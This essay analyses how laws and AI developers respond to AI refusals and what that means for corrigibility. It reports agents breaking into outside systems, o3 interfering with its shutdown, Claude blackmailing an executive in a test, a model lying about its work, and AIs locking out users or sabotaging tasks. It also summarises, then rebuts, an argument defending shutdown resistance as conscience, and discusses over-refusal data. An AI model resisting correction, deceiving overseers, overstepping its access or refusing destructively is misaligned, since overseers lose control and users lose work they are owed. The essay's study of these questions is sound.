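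China sets numerical limits on both answering questions a chatbot should refuse and refusing questions it should answer. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers of public chatbots must keep a set of test questions for each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Many of the questions it should refuse are political, so few democracies would copy them. But the method is sensible, because a regulator that tests only for dangerous answers gives developers no legal reason to care how many harmless questions their models refuse.

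Most of these rules are compatible as written. A model can refuse to make a sexual image of a child and still stop when its operator presses a stop button. Conflict arises when a government customer wants something the developer's rules forbid, because a law written to restrain private users may not settle whether an army or police force should be able to override the refusal.

### What drew the European Commission's attention

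The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's agent break-ins, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). This would be the AI Act's first major enforcement case, and it concerns agents that did too much. Proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

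The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, shortly after the first disclosures. It sent the companies formal requests after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked whether the agents had entered the systems of any EU-based organisations.

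The case resembles Cruise's in that outsiders were affected, a machine had gone beyond its operators' control, and officials were dissatisfied with what the companies had told them. An ordinary refusal usually has none of these features. But the regulators' legal position is weaker than California's was, because the AI Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, while lawyers dispute the Act's reach. If the Commission loses that argument, it will have much less power over what happens before a model's release, including failed shutdown tests.

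### What people want in workplaces, policing and war

Voters in many countries would probably support tighter rules, but they may disagree about what the rules should require. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

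Proposals that aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than those that aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other choices. This probably understates the preference, because in roughly 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, people chose safety about three times in five, by a rough calculation. The preference appeared in every country, though it was not statistically significant in China. It was stronger among people who thought AI's effects on society were unpredictable, which suggests that an unexplained refusal could increase support for regulation even if it hurt nobody.

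People preferred safety about equally in the workplace, policing and war, but their preference for government control varied. They preferred rules made by governments to rules made by firms in policing and war, but had no clear preference in the workplace. They also wanted international rules more strongly for war than for work or policing, although Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules overall, and Chinese participants preferred national ones.

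In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic could cite the support for safety in these results, and the Department could cite the support for government authority in war. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask whether a safer military AI is one that obeys its commanders or one that sometimes refuses. People may also have chosen "government authorities" because they wanted the state to restrain companies, not because they thought an army should be free to use AI however it liked. In the workplace, a refusal that annoys an employer seems more likely to remain a matter between the employer and the supplier.

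Public support does not guarantee action. According to Lundgren and Tallberg, the EU's approach comes closest to what their survey participants wanted, but the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems a few months after the survey.

### Which refusals would lead to which laws

The likely response depends on who suffers from the refusal and whether officials already have the power to act.

| What happens | Who suffers | Likely legal response |
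|---|---|---|
| A company's terms or a model's training obstruct a government's work | An agency that can buy from somebody else | Stricter contract terms, or a procurement ban if relations are bad |
| A system refuses in the middle of vital work | Patients, passengers or other bystanders | Suspension where permits exist, then duties to provide human override and a backup |
| A system works around an order to stop | Possibly nobody | An investigation and incident reports, with a shutdown mandate more likely after an injury |
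| A company hides a refusal or secretly weakens answers | Customers who relied on the product | Disclosure duties, or penalties for misleading people |
| A chatbot declines harmless requests | Many users, each slightly | Nothing |

The prediction about procurement is the safest, because a government can change what it buys without passing a law, and the United States has already done so. A refusal by the model itself might also lead a government to change what it buys, but an agency that trusts its supplier may ask for a fix instead, as the CDC did.

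Shutdown mandates are harder to pass than their popularity might suggest. California's governor vetoed one and the EU has delayed another. Such mandates are also a poor remedy for refusals. If a hospital's AI system stops scheduling operations, switching it off does not help the patients, who need staff or a second system to take over. Legislators might still choose a shutdown mandate if the press frames the refusal as a revolt.

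Disclosure duties face less resistance, and they leave developers free to decide what their models refuse. California's lawmakers settled for them after the veto. Companies can make such duties more likely by concealing things. Fable 5's hidden limits mostly inconvenienced AI researchers, but if a similar limit had weakened answers about drug doses, regulators might have treated it much as California treated Cruise's incomplete video.

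A child victim would make new legislation much more likely. Nearly every member of the House voted for the MySpace bill, and a chatbot that refused to help a child in danger would create similar pressure. Lawmakers would also remember cases in which chatbots had given children harmful answers, so they might not ban refusals. They could instead extend the approach of Senate Bill 243 and require a chatbot to refer a distressed user to a person whenever it declines to help.

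There are good reasons to doubt these predictions. No legislature is known to have passed a major law because an AI system openly refused an order, so the predictions rely on cases involving dogs, websites, cars and a contract dispute. Those cases are also unrepresentative, because researchers who study panic-driven law look for alarms that led to at least a bill, and the many that led to nothing are harder to find. The European investigations may never open, and the full D.C. Circuit could overturn the ruling that made it easy to exclude Anthropic. Congress could also override state AI laws, which would remove some of the rules described here and leave procurement as the main way for U.S. officials to react.

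## How developers are likely to respond

AI developers can respond to public anger much faster than legislators can, because they can retrain a model or loosen a filter within weeks. They have to decide how suspicious a request must be before the model refuses it. They face pressure to raise that threshold when people complain about refusals and to lower it when people blame chatbots for deaths.

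### The refusal threshold

Let q be the chance that a request is harmful. If the model answers a harmful request, the developer bears a cost c_h, perhaps from lawsuits or bad publicity. If the model refuses a harmless request, the developer bears a cost c_r, mostly from annoyed customers. Answering has an expected cost of q × c_h, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c_r. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

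q > c_r / (c_r + c_h).

Suppose a wrongful answer is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The model should then refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Public reaction can change how bad either mistake is, and so move that threshold.

| What happens | c_r | c_h | Threshold | Harmless requests refused per harmful one, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 1 | 99 | 1% | 99 |
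| A backlash against refusals | 5 | 99 | 4.8% | about 20 |
| A death that people blame on an answer | 1 | 999 | 0.1% | 999 |
| Both | 5 | 999 | 0.5% | about 200 |

After the backlash, the model answers the 2% request that it used to refuse, and after the death, it refuses the 0.5% request that it used to answer. The threshold depends only on how damaging one kind of mistake is relative to the other, so it would stay the same if both became ten times as damaging. But the developer would then have a much stronger reason to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

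Developers will probably make their models refuse less often on most subjects and more often on a few. This is because a backlash against refusals is usually about refusals in general, while a death linked to an AI system draws attention to one kind of request.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the developer's own losses. A patient who can't get a lab result explained may lose far more than the developer does, and the developer is affected only if the patient complains or leaves. Most over-refusals never reach the news, so c_r is probably too low in ordinary times, and a backlash could correct it.

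The formula also assumes that a refusal prevents the harm, but the user may get the same answer from another chatbot. If refusals prevent only half the harm, the threshold in the first row rises from 1% to about 2%. A developer may ignore this, because the public will blame the company whose model gave the answer even if a rival's model would have given it too.

Developers can't observe q either. The model has to infer q from the request, and single words can mislead it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program.

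### Pressure to refuse less

Researchers measure over-refusal with sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous. These benchmarks count thousands of needless refusals, each too minor to interest a reporter, and produce a score that customers and rivals can compare.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 openly available models for both over-refusal and harmful answers. These are some of its results on OR-Bench, one of the main benchmarks.

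| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama and DeepSeek look like models with different thresholds. But a difference in threshold alone can't explain why Qwen did better than Llama on both measures and Airavata did worse. Across all 21 models, the two kinds of error were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032).

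The earlier test of 32 models found a correlation of 0.89 between declining dangerous requests and declining harmless ones, which seems to contradict this. But that test counted refusals, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers, so a model could pass their test by answering a dangerous prompt without saying anything harmful. Their sample of 21 models is also too small to rule out a moderate correlation, and the AI judges often disagreed about which answers were harmful. Still, Qwen's results suggest that a developer can sometimes reduce over-refusal without making a model more dangerous.

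Several research groups are trying to reduce refusals of harmless requests. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that when a model wrongly refuses, words that could begin a proper answer are still among its candidates for the next word. A method that adjusts the odds between those candidates cut refusals of harmless questions by 10.35% on average, while refusals of malicious ones rose by 0.13%. Progress with text may not carry over to speech. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts speech, refused 48.8% of harmless spoken requests that sounded suspicious.

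OpenAI made a more basic change in 2025, when it stopped training its models to choose only between full answers and refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with the old approach using two requests for the same details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's older o3 model fully answered the one worded like an engineering problem and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

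GPT-5 learned to answer harmless requests in full, give only general guidance where details could be dangerous, and decline the rest with a brief reason and an alternative. During training, each reply got a helpfulness score and a safety score, both from 0 to 1, and the reward was the product of the two. A clearly dangerous answer got no reward, however helpful it was. To use invented scores, a flat refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while safe general advice might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learned to prefer the general advice.

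A partial answer is a middle option between the refusal and the full answer that the threshold formula compares. It helps an honest user more than a refusal would, while giving a malicious user less than a full answer would.

OpenAI tested the new method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, using two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The method made replies safer when a request had both good and bad uses, kept safety about the same for malicious requests, and made the model more helpful. OpenAI wrote the policies and ran the tests itself, so independent confirmation would be useful.

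The change didn't simply make the model more permissive, since GPT-5 withheld the fireworks details that o3 had given. Yuan and colleagues justify it on technical grounds, not as a response to complaints, so although it shows where developers are heading, it is weak evidence that public anger pushed them there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still has a section on these partial answers, including those from models acting as agents.

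### OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest example of the push towards caution is OpenAI's decision, announced on 28 September 2026, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to the Wall Street Journal's report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

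These faults were dishonesty and overreach, so the decision isn't direct evidence that developers will make models refuse more. But one obvious remedy for overreach is to make models ask permission more often, and a user who comes back to an unfinished job may not care whether the model refused or was waiting for approval. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

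Jain cited test results, and it is hard to tell how much public pressure contributed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already paused its largest planned training run in August after an unreleased model got into outside systems. OpenAI paused training again in September after further incidents. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Any developer in that position would have expected a new incident to be unusually damaging, which means a high c_h in the formula.

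Caution also had drawbacks for OpenAI. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) noted that the company's annual developer conference was the next day and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson praised the decision but thought it negligent to leave such choices to private companies, because rivals that are behind have strong reasons to release their models anyway.

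OpenAI kept the older GPT-6 Astra on the market. On the day of the announcement, the UK AI Security Institute reported that this model had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Developers will probably be more willing to hold back a new model than to withdraw one that customers already depend on.

### The penalty for publishing

A developer that publishes a test in which its model disobeyed gives reporters a headline that may frighten the public, though the results are useful mainly to a few specialists. Claude Opus 4 became known as the model that would report its users, although other companies' models behaved the same way. Fortune (2025) complained that headlines about blackmail and deceit made people wonder whether their chatbot was plotting against them, when the tests had used fictional scenarios to find problems that needed fixing. It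 quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that only a small minority of people need such information.

OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-6.1 Astra decision got a mixed reception. CBS News ran a restrained headline, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Gangwar (2026) told much the same story in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, but made the model sound like a criminal. Few users would have noticed if OpenAI had quietly moved on to the next version.

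Developers are most tempted to say nothing about models that outsiders can't test, because silence works best when the public has few other ways of finding out. Palisade could run its shutdown experiment on o3 because OpenAI sold access to it, but hardly anyone outside a company can check a model that the company never releases.

Frightening disclosures can also help a company, since they imply that its technology is powerful. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what AI leaders had to gain from their warnings. Jackson expected people to accuse OpenAI of seeking attention, but saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of danger, which may be reducing the commercial benefit of alarming people.

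### Whether companies disclose less than they did

AI companies became less open in 2025, by one broad measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored them out of 100 for what they reveal about matters such as training data, risks and how their products are used. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies, such as xAI, which scored 14. But some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose. The large American developers scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

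Disclosure about disobedience seems to have grown, at least at OpenAI. In 2025 the company released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety results, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. The GPT-6 Astra card, by contrast, covers whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken, and what two outside organisations found when they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". Seven weeks after dropping a model partly for dishonesty, OpenAI admitted in its announcement of the GPT-6.2 models that in two tests they failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had.

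Companies are less forthcoming when they change their own safety promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' policies for testing for catastrophic risks and responding to them. The developers' own accounts of the revisions failed to identify 64% of the important changes, or 30% if a vague mention counts as identifying a change. They left out 70% of the changes that weakened a promise and 52% of those that strengthened one. An AI model did the first round of coding, and no second person independently repeated Zhu's judgements, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

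Companies varied widely in how they disclosed changes to their safety policies. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five revisions of its main safety policy, whereas xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. A developer that wanted to stop testing for some kind of disobedience could currently remove its promise to do so with little risk that anyone would notice.

### Rules that could reward candour

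Mandatory reporting can reduce the advantage of staying silent, because a company looks less unusual when its rivals must report the same things. But existing laws have large gaps. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. LawAI argued that state laws might not have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in, and that even a mandatory report would contain very little.

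The US government began to demand more from AI developers in October 2026, after Anthropic told it that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website when a practice form failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a new White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael in charge of designing the process.

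Michael was the official who had called Anthropic a national security threat, and government lawyers had used the CDC refusals against the company in court. A developer on bad terms with Washington could reasonably worry about how officials would use a candid report.

Developers can also be criticised for reporting an incident late. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. Anthropic would have avoided that criticism if it had said nothing and nobody else had traced the tip.

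NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to notify the government and share information publicly, but the advice is voluntary. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An ordinary refusal doesn't fit this definition, so a developer could follow the advice completely without revealing how often its models refuse harmless requests.

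Hoefer also warns that a frank report of what failed and when engineers knew would help anyone suing or prosecuting the company. GovAI recommends trying "safe harbours", which would give companies some protection if they report early and candidly. It also wants mandatory reports to cover near misses and independent investigators to examine serious cases. Companies might also tell regulators things they wouldn't publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes public documents from the private reports that some new rules require. Private reports would avoid alarming headlines, but the public would have to trust the regulators who read them.

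### Explaining, redirecting or hiding

Developers can also change how a refusal is worded without changing how readily the model refuses. Older models often used a stock sentence. Li and colleagues collected 144 refusals from GPT-4o that gave no reason, and 72% were identical. Newer models give reasons more often, and users in experiments disliked refusals with reasons somewhat less than those without.

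Explaining a refusal builds trust only if the explanation is true. Claude Opus 5.5's filter returned a code without a reason. This was unhelpful, but a standard sentence about ethics would have misled people about refusals that depended on the order of the options. A detailed explanation can also show a malicious user which words to change. Developers will therefore probably explain the general rule but not the exact trigger.

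Developers may also try to make refusals less preachy. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-step severity scale that puts scolding the user in the worst category and ranks a refusal that cites policy as worse than a plain one. Discouraging scolding makes sense, but discouraging mentions of policy may be a mistake, since people seem to accept a machine that applies a known rule more readily than one that makes its own. A model that avoids mentioning policy also makes it harder for users to see that the company is responsible.

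Offering an alternative gives the user something to do next. GPT-5 openly refused to provide the fireworks details, then offered to draft questions for an equipment supplier. *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly keeps the decision to refuse but steers the reply towards explanation and constructive help. A useful alternative should preserve trust, though a professional who needs one number may find a page of general advice more irritating than a short refusal.

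Developers will be most tempted to hide the limits on what their systems will do, because users tend to rate a vague answer above an open refusal. OpenAI's training method doesn't fully remove this temptation. It rewards transparent refusals as part of helpfulness but has no separate reward for telling users that an answer leaves something out, so a model could learn to give smooth, incomplete answers that both users and graders like.

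The anger over Fable 5's hidden limits shows the risk of hiding limits from users. In the threshold formula, hiding a limit postpones c_r rather than reducing it, and adds the chance of a scandal. It also damages trust in answers the limit never affected. Once users know that a model sometimes weakens its answers on purpose, they have reason to suspect that any poor answer was deliberate, even when it was a mistake.

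## What the reactions do to corrigibility

When users complain about refusals, a developer can loosen a filter so that the model does more of what they ask. Public reaction may also affect corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown, which would matter far more if AI systems became hard to control. Some people worry that alarm at refusals will lead developers to build dangerously obedient machines, while others worry that praise for refusals will lead people to excuse machines that resist control. Alarm may also do good by keeping developers working on off switches.

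### Whether alarm leads to total obedience

The argument against alarm has three premises:

1. Alarming refusals make people want AI that obeys every order.
2. Developers give them what they want.
3. AI that obeys every order is more dangerous than AI that sometimes declines, especially when a bad person gives the orders.

Few people seem to want total obedience. Most complaints about chatbot refusals involve harmless questions, and two-thirds of Americans in the Morning Consult poll said companies have a responsibility to set limits on AI. Governments are more likely to demand total obedience. *Anthropic and the Department of War* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter article written during the dispute, quotes an Axios report that officials might force Anthropic to adapt Claude "without any safeguards". But the contract language the Pentagon asked for covered only lawful uses. Mowshowitz also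 notes that a contract has little effect on what Claude is willing to do, so Anthropic could have dropped both of its limits without making the model obey every order.

Developers have reasons not to supply such a model. Mowshowitz expects an obedient version of Claude to lag behind the main one, because Anthropic would have to repeat the work at every update. But a government might not need Anthropic's help. *AI character is a big deal*, by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, describes a scenario in which a president accuses a company of building an ideological weapon. The government then sidelines the company's model and uses a competitor's, which simply follows instructions.

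*The HAL dilemma* (2025), an article from the American think tank Brookings, argues that an AI that obeys too well is a greater threat than one that rebels. Its examples include trading software that caused a sudden market crash while pursuing profit, and YouTube's recommendation system, which promoted controversy because it kept people watching. An AI told to maximise profits might similarly decide to get rid of regulatory oversight.

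These are examples of badly chosen goals, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a malicious person gives a clear order. The article's main example, HAL 9000, is also an odd model of obedience, because it kills the crew for the sake of its mission while disobeying the astronaut who tells it to open the door. The crew would have been much safer if HAL had let them switch it off, even if it sometimes declined a task.

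Mowshowitz has a better argument about misuse. A model that obeys any order will also obey someone who has hijacked access to it, so refusals protect the owner in that case. They offer less protection if someone steals the model itself, since a capable thief could probably train the refusals away.

Mowshowitz also predicts that obedience training would damage a model's values more widely. He thinks a model that learns to carry out any order takes on the character of something that doesn't care whom it hurts, and then misbehaves in tasks that nobody meant to change. It might write insecure code or fake software test results. Researchers call this spread "emergent misalignment". Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gives the best-known example, in which a model trained on a small amount of insecure code became toxic in most other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* found something similar when a model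 learned to cheat.

Those experiments are good evidence that bad habits spread, but none of them trained a model to obey. A model that learns to cheat has learned to do something wrong, whereas a model that carries out a cruel order might learn only to do what people tell it. Mowshowitz's claim is a reasonable guess until someone tests it directly by training copies of one model to follow increasingly cruel orders and then examining how they behave on unrelated tasks.

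Some people expect obedience to make models safer. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that several acquaintances prefer training models just to obey. They fear that a model with long-term goals could subvert human control for the greater good, which a model that only follows its current instructions would have no reason to do. The acquaintances and Mowshowitz could both be right, because an obedient model might be less likely to act against its owner but more likely to help a bad owner hurt other people.

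The argument against alarm is therefore strongest for armies and police forces, which are the most likely to want obedient AI and can do the most damage with it. For ordinary chatbots, a backlash is more likely to lead to a better filter than to a model that will do anything it is told.

### Whether praise makes resistance respectable

The opposite worry is that people who applaud a model for refusing to do something terrible will come to believe it has a conscience, and will then excuse it when it blocks an attempt to retrain it. Nobody could then correct the model's values if they were wrong.

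So far, AI systems have received little praise for refusing orders. Chatbot users dislike nearly all refusals, and the support in the Pentagon dispute was for a company, not an AI. But at least one writer has moved from defending refusal to defending resistance. In *Moral Responsibility or Obedience*, Boland (2025) argues that two safety tests showed early ethical reasoning rather than rebellion. In one, OpenAI's o3 interfered with its own shutdown. In the other, Anthropic gave Claude access to a fictional company's email and told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. Claude discovered that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down, and it threatened to expose him.

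Boland points to Claude's written reasoning, which listed harm to American interests among the consequences of accepting shutdown. He takes this as a sign that the model saw the situation as morally significant. He also cites the Nuremberg trials, which rejected obedience as an excuse for immoral acts, and asks what developers teach a model when they penalise it for following its conscience instead of an order.

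The o3 test is a poor example of conscience, because the model was solving basic maths problems and no one would have suffered if it had stopped. Clearer instructions also made the interference less common, which suggests confusion about priorities more than moral conviction. Claude did have a mission in Anthropic's scenario, but few people would be persuaded by a human employee who blackmailed his boss and said it was for the good of American industry. Boland fairly complains that the scenario was a caricature with a vague mission, which makes it weak evidence of ethical judgement as well as of rebellion.

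Boland is more convincing when he compares AI systems with doctors, soldiers and civil servants. "We do not consider these professionals safe when they are merely obedient," he writes, and he wants safety tests to allow for ethical disobedience in extreme cases. But his examples mostly support letting AI systems decline orders, not letting them resist being replaced. A surgeon who refuses to operate does not stop another surgeon from doing so, and we expect a soldier who refuses an unlawful order to hand over his weapon if his superiors relieve him of duty.

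A more basic reply to Boland is that a system with mistaken values would be just as confident as one with good values, so its confidence can't show which kind it is. OpenAI makes this point in its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report on the October revision, GPT's judgements may be wrong even when it is confident, and they do not take priority over the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing it.

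Even a model with fairly good judgment shouldn't resist correction, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose a model disputes 100 attempts to correct it and is right in 90 cases. If it always gives way, its developers make 90 bad changes, each doing 1 unit of harm because they can later notice and undo it. If it always resists, it blocks 10 changes it needed, each doing, say, 20 units of harm because the model goes on behaving badly. Giving way therefore does 90 units of harm and resisting does 200. Resisting would be better only if blocking a needed correction were less than nine times as harmful as accepting a bad one.

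That condition could hold if the bad correction were irreversible, for instance if somebody retrained a military model to help overthrow a government. But the people deciding whether to trust the model would still have to know that it was right 90% of the time, and they could not rely on its own claims. Mizusaki, in *Obedience Is Not Enough*, accepts that AI should sometimes refuse on ethical grounds but wants outsiders to audit it, because its self-evaluation can fail.

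### Whether alarm keeps developers working on shutdown

A good off switch earns a company very little while everything is going well, so developers may neglect it unless people are frightened. Alarm therefore makes AI safer if it leads developers to work on correction and shutdown and that work succeeds.

Events in late 2026 are consistent with this. On 29 October, about three months after companies began disclosing the agent break-ins, OpenAI added a principle on supporting human oversight to the Model Spec. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads", on its *Safety* news page.

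The timing doesn't prove that alarm was the cause. OpenAI had also revised the Spec on 18 August, when the first break-ins were already public. That version told models not to make avoiding shutdown a goal but had no separate section on cooperating with oversight. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the October update to models becoming smarter and taking more consequential actions.

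The public alarm that autumn was about agents breaking into computers. Alarm is useful when it is about AI systems resisting shutdown, but mostly wasted on ordinary refusals. If people are alarmed that a chatbot won't explain a blood test, its developer has a reason to reduce refusals but not to improve the off switch. Alarm can even do harm if companies stop publishing failed shutdown tests to avoid frightening people.

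### Declining openly without resisting

Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted a middle position, in which a model may openly decline some tasks but must not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist correction.

The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 compares Claude to a conscientious objector. Claude may refuse to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, even if Anthropic gives the instruction. It may disagree strongly through legitimate channels, but it must not lie, commit sabotage or try to copy itself out of its developer's control. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a related passage about tasks that Claude decides to do only in part. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it must make clear that it is holding back and must not pass off deliberately poor work as its best. When Anthropic secretly weakened Fable 5's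 answers, it did to users roughly what this passage forbids Claude to do.

OpenAI's revised Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company calling the first "the foundation of this approach". The Spec's oversight principle has the highest of five levels of authority, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. 日本時事新聞 reports that GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, evaluate, correct, replace or shut it down. It must not hide relevant information or evade monitoring, even indirectly, and it must not undermine human control of future models. If it disagrees with a decision, it should object through proper channels where they exist. OpenAI admits that the models it sells do not yet fully follow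 the Spec.

| | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | Cultivating good character | Rules with ranked levels of authority |
| Legitimate instructions the model finds abhorrent | Claude may decline to take part | GPT may object, but its own judgement does not take priority; fixed limits still rule out uses such as mass surveillance |
| Correction and shutdown | Claude may object but must not resist by illegitimate means | GPT must cooperate and may object through proper channels |
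| Openness | Claude must make clear that it isn't helping, but need not give reasons | Users of OpenAI's own products should be able to learn the important rules and the reasons for them |

The documents differ most on whose moral judgement can justify a refusal. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published before the revision, argued that models should not decide for themselves which instructions are good for society. If OpenAI trained them to do so, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Anthropic leaves more to Claude's conscience, which Emil Michael objected to on the Pentagon's behalf. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the revision may have widened the contrast between OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

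OpenAI's approach should be easier to defend in public, because people seem to accept a machine that applies rules more readily than one that makes them. But rules can fail to cover situations their writers did not foresee, or produce bad results in them. The Pattison study found models refusing to help people evade indefensible rules, and a model that only ranks authorities would have little basis for doing better. OpenAI recognises the problem and now asks its models to use judgement where their instructions don't cover a case. The companies' approaches may therefore differ less in practice than their written policies suggest.

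### Refusals that do damage

Some AI systems have refused in ways that neither document seems to allow. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, November 2026), another LessWrong post, collects examples. One AI locked a person out of their company's AI system for more than 24 hours. Another wrote notes into its memory files to prevent other copies from finishing a task.

The post argues that an AI should stop, say that it can't continue, and do nothing else. The company that provides it may ban the user or call the authorities, but the AI should not make that decision. One reason is that if an AI will lock out anyone who appears to be doing something terrible, an attacker can plant an incriminating file and let the AI shut down the victim's business. Real criminals can run the AI inside an isolated virtual machine, where a lockout achieves nothing, so legitimate users would suffer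 most.

A model that learns to sabotage users when it thinks they deserve it might also sabotage the developers who try to correct it, hadad warns. Mowshowitz expects habits learned in obedience training to spread in the same way, but nobody has demonstrated either effect. The commercial argument is less speculative. Hospitals and banks won't keep an AI that might lock them out, and if the most cautious developers sell such models, customers will move to less cautious developers.

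The post is less clear about one of its own examples, in which a safety filter detects a hacking attempt hidden in a document and hands the work to a weaker model, which the hacker can fool more easily. Nobody intended the handoff to harm the user, and a rule against sabotage would not prevent it. The developer has to design the filter to stop the work instead.

### Four hard cases

In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought describes an unlawful order from a lawful commander. General Rennick commands an army corps of autonomous vehicles and drones through a single AI. He says that foreign intelligence has compromised the government, and orders the AI to seize the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam Congress's communications and disperse protesters. The middle position works well here. The AI should refuse, say so, and alert other authorities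 if it has a legitimate way to reach them. It should not take control of the corps and arrest the general.

In Davidson's harder version of the case, Rennick produces a genuine memo in which the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, finds the deployment lawful. The AI thinks the legal reasoning is bad, but it does not know that the head of the office is an associate of the general. It may help carry out a coup if it obeys, but refusing would put its own reading of the law above that of an official body. The middle position permits the refusal but doesn't settle whether the AI should refuse. A developer would have to decide that beforehand, perhaps by requiring a second authority, such as a court or congressional leaders, to confirm any order to use force against the government. That rule would slow the response to a real insurrection.

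The middle position has another weakness in emergencies. In a scenario from hadad, an AI is doing routine maintenance on a hospital's records when a filter mistakes the work for hacking. The AI locks the records, leaving doctors without them in the middle of operations. The middle position forbids the lockout, but an AI that stopped halfway through the maintenance could leave the records just as unusable. For urgent work, an AI that declines openly also needs to leave things in a state that people can take over, and it should raise any objection before it starts.

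A doctor who begs the AI to continue may fail, because developers train models to resist emotional appeals, which people also use to trick the models. The hospital needs an override that depends on who the doctor is rather than how persuasive she sounds. Slavkovik and colleagues would allow such an override for some refusals, provided that someone tracks who becomes liable.

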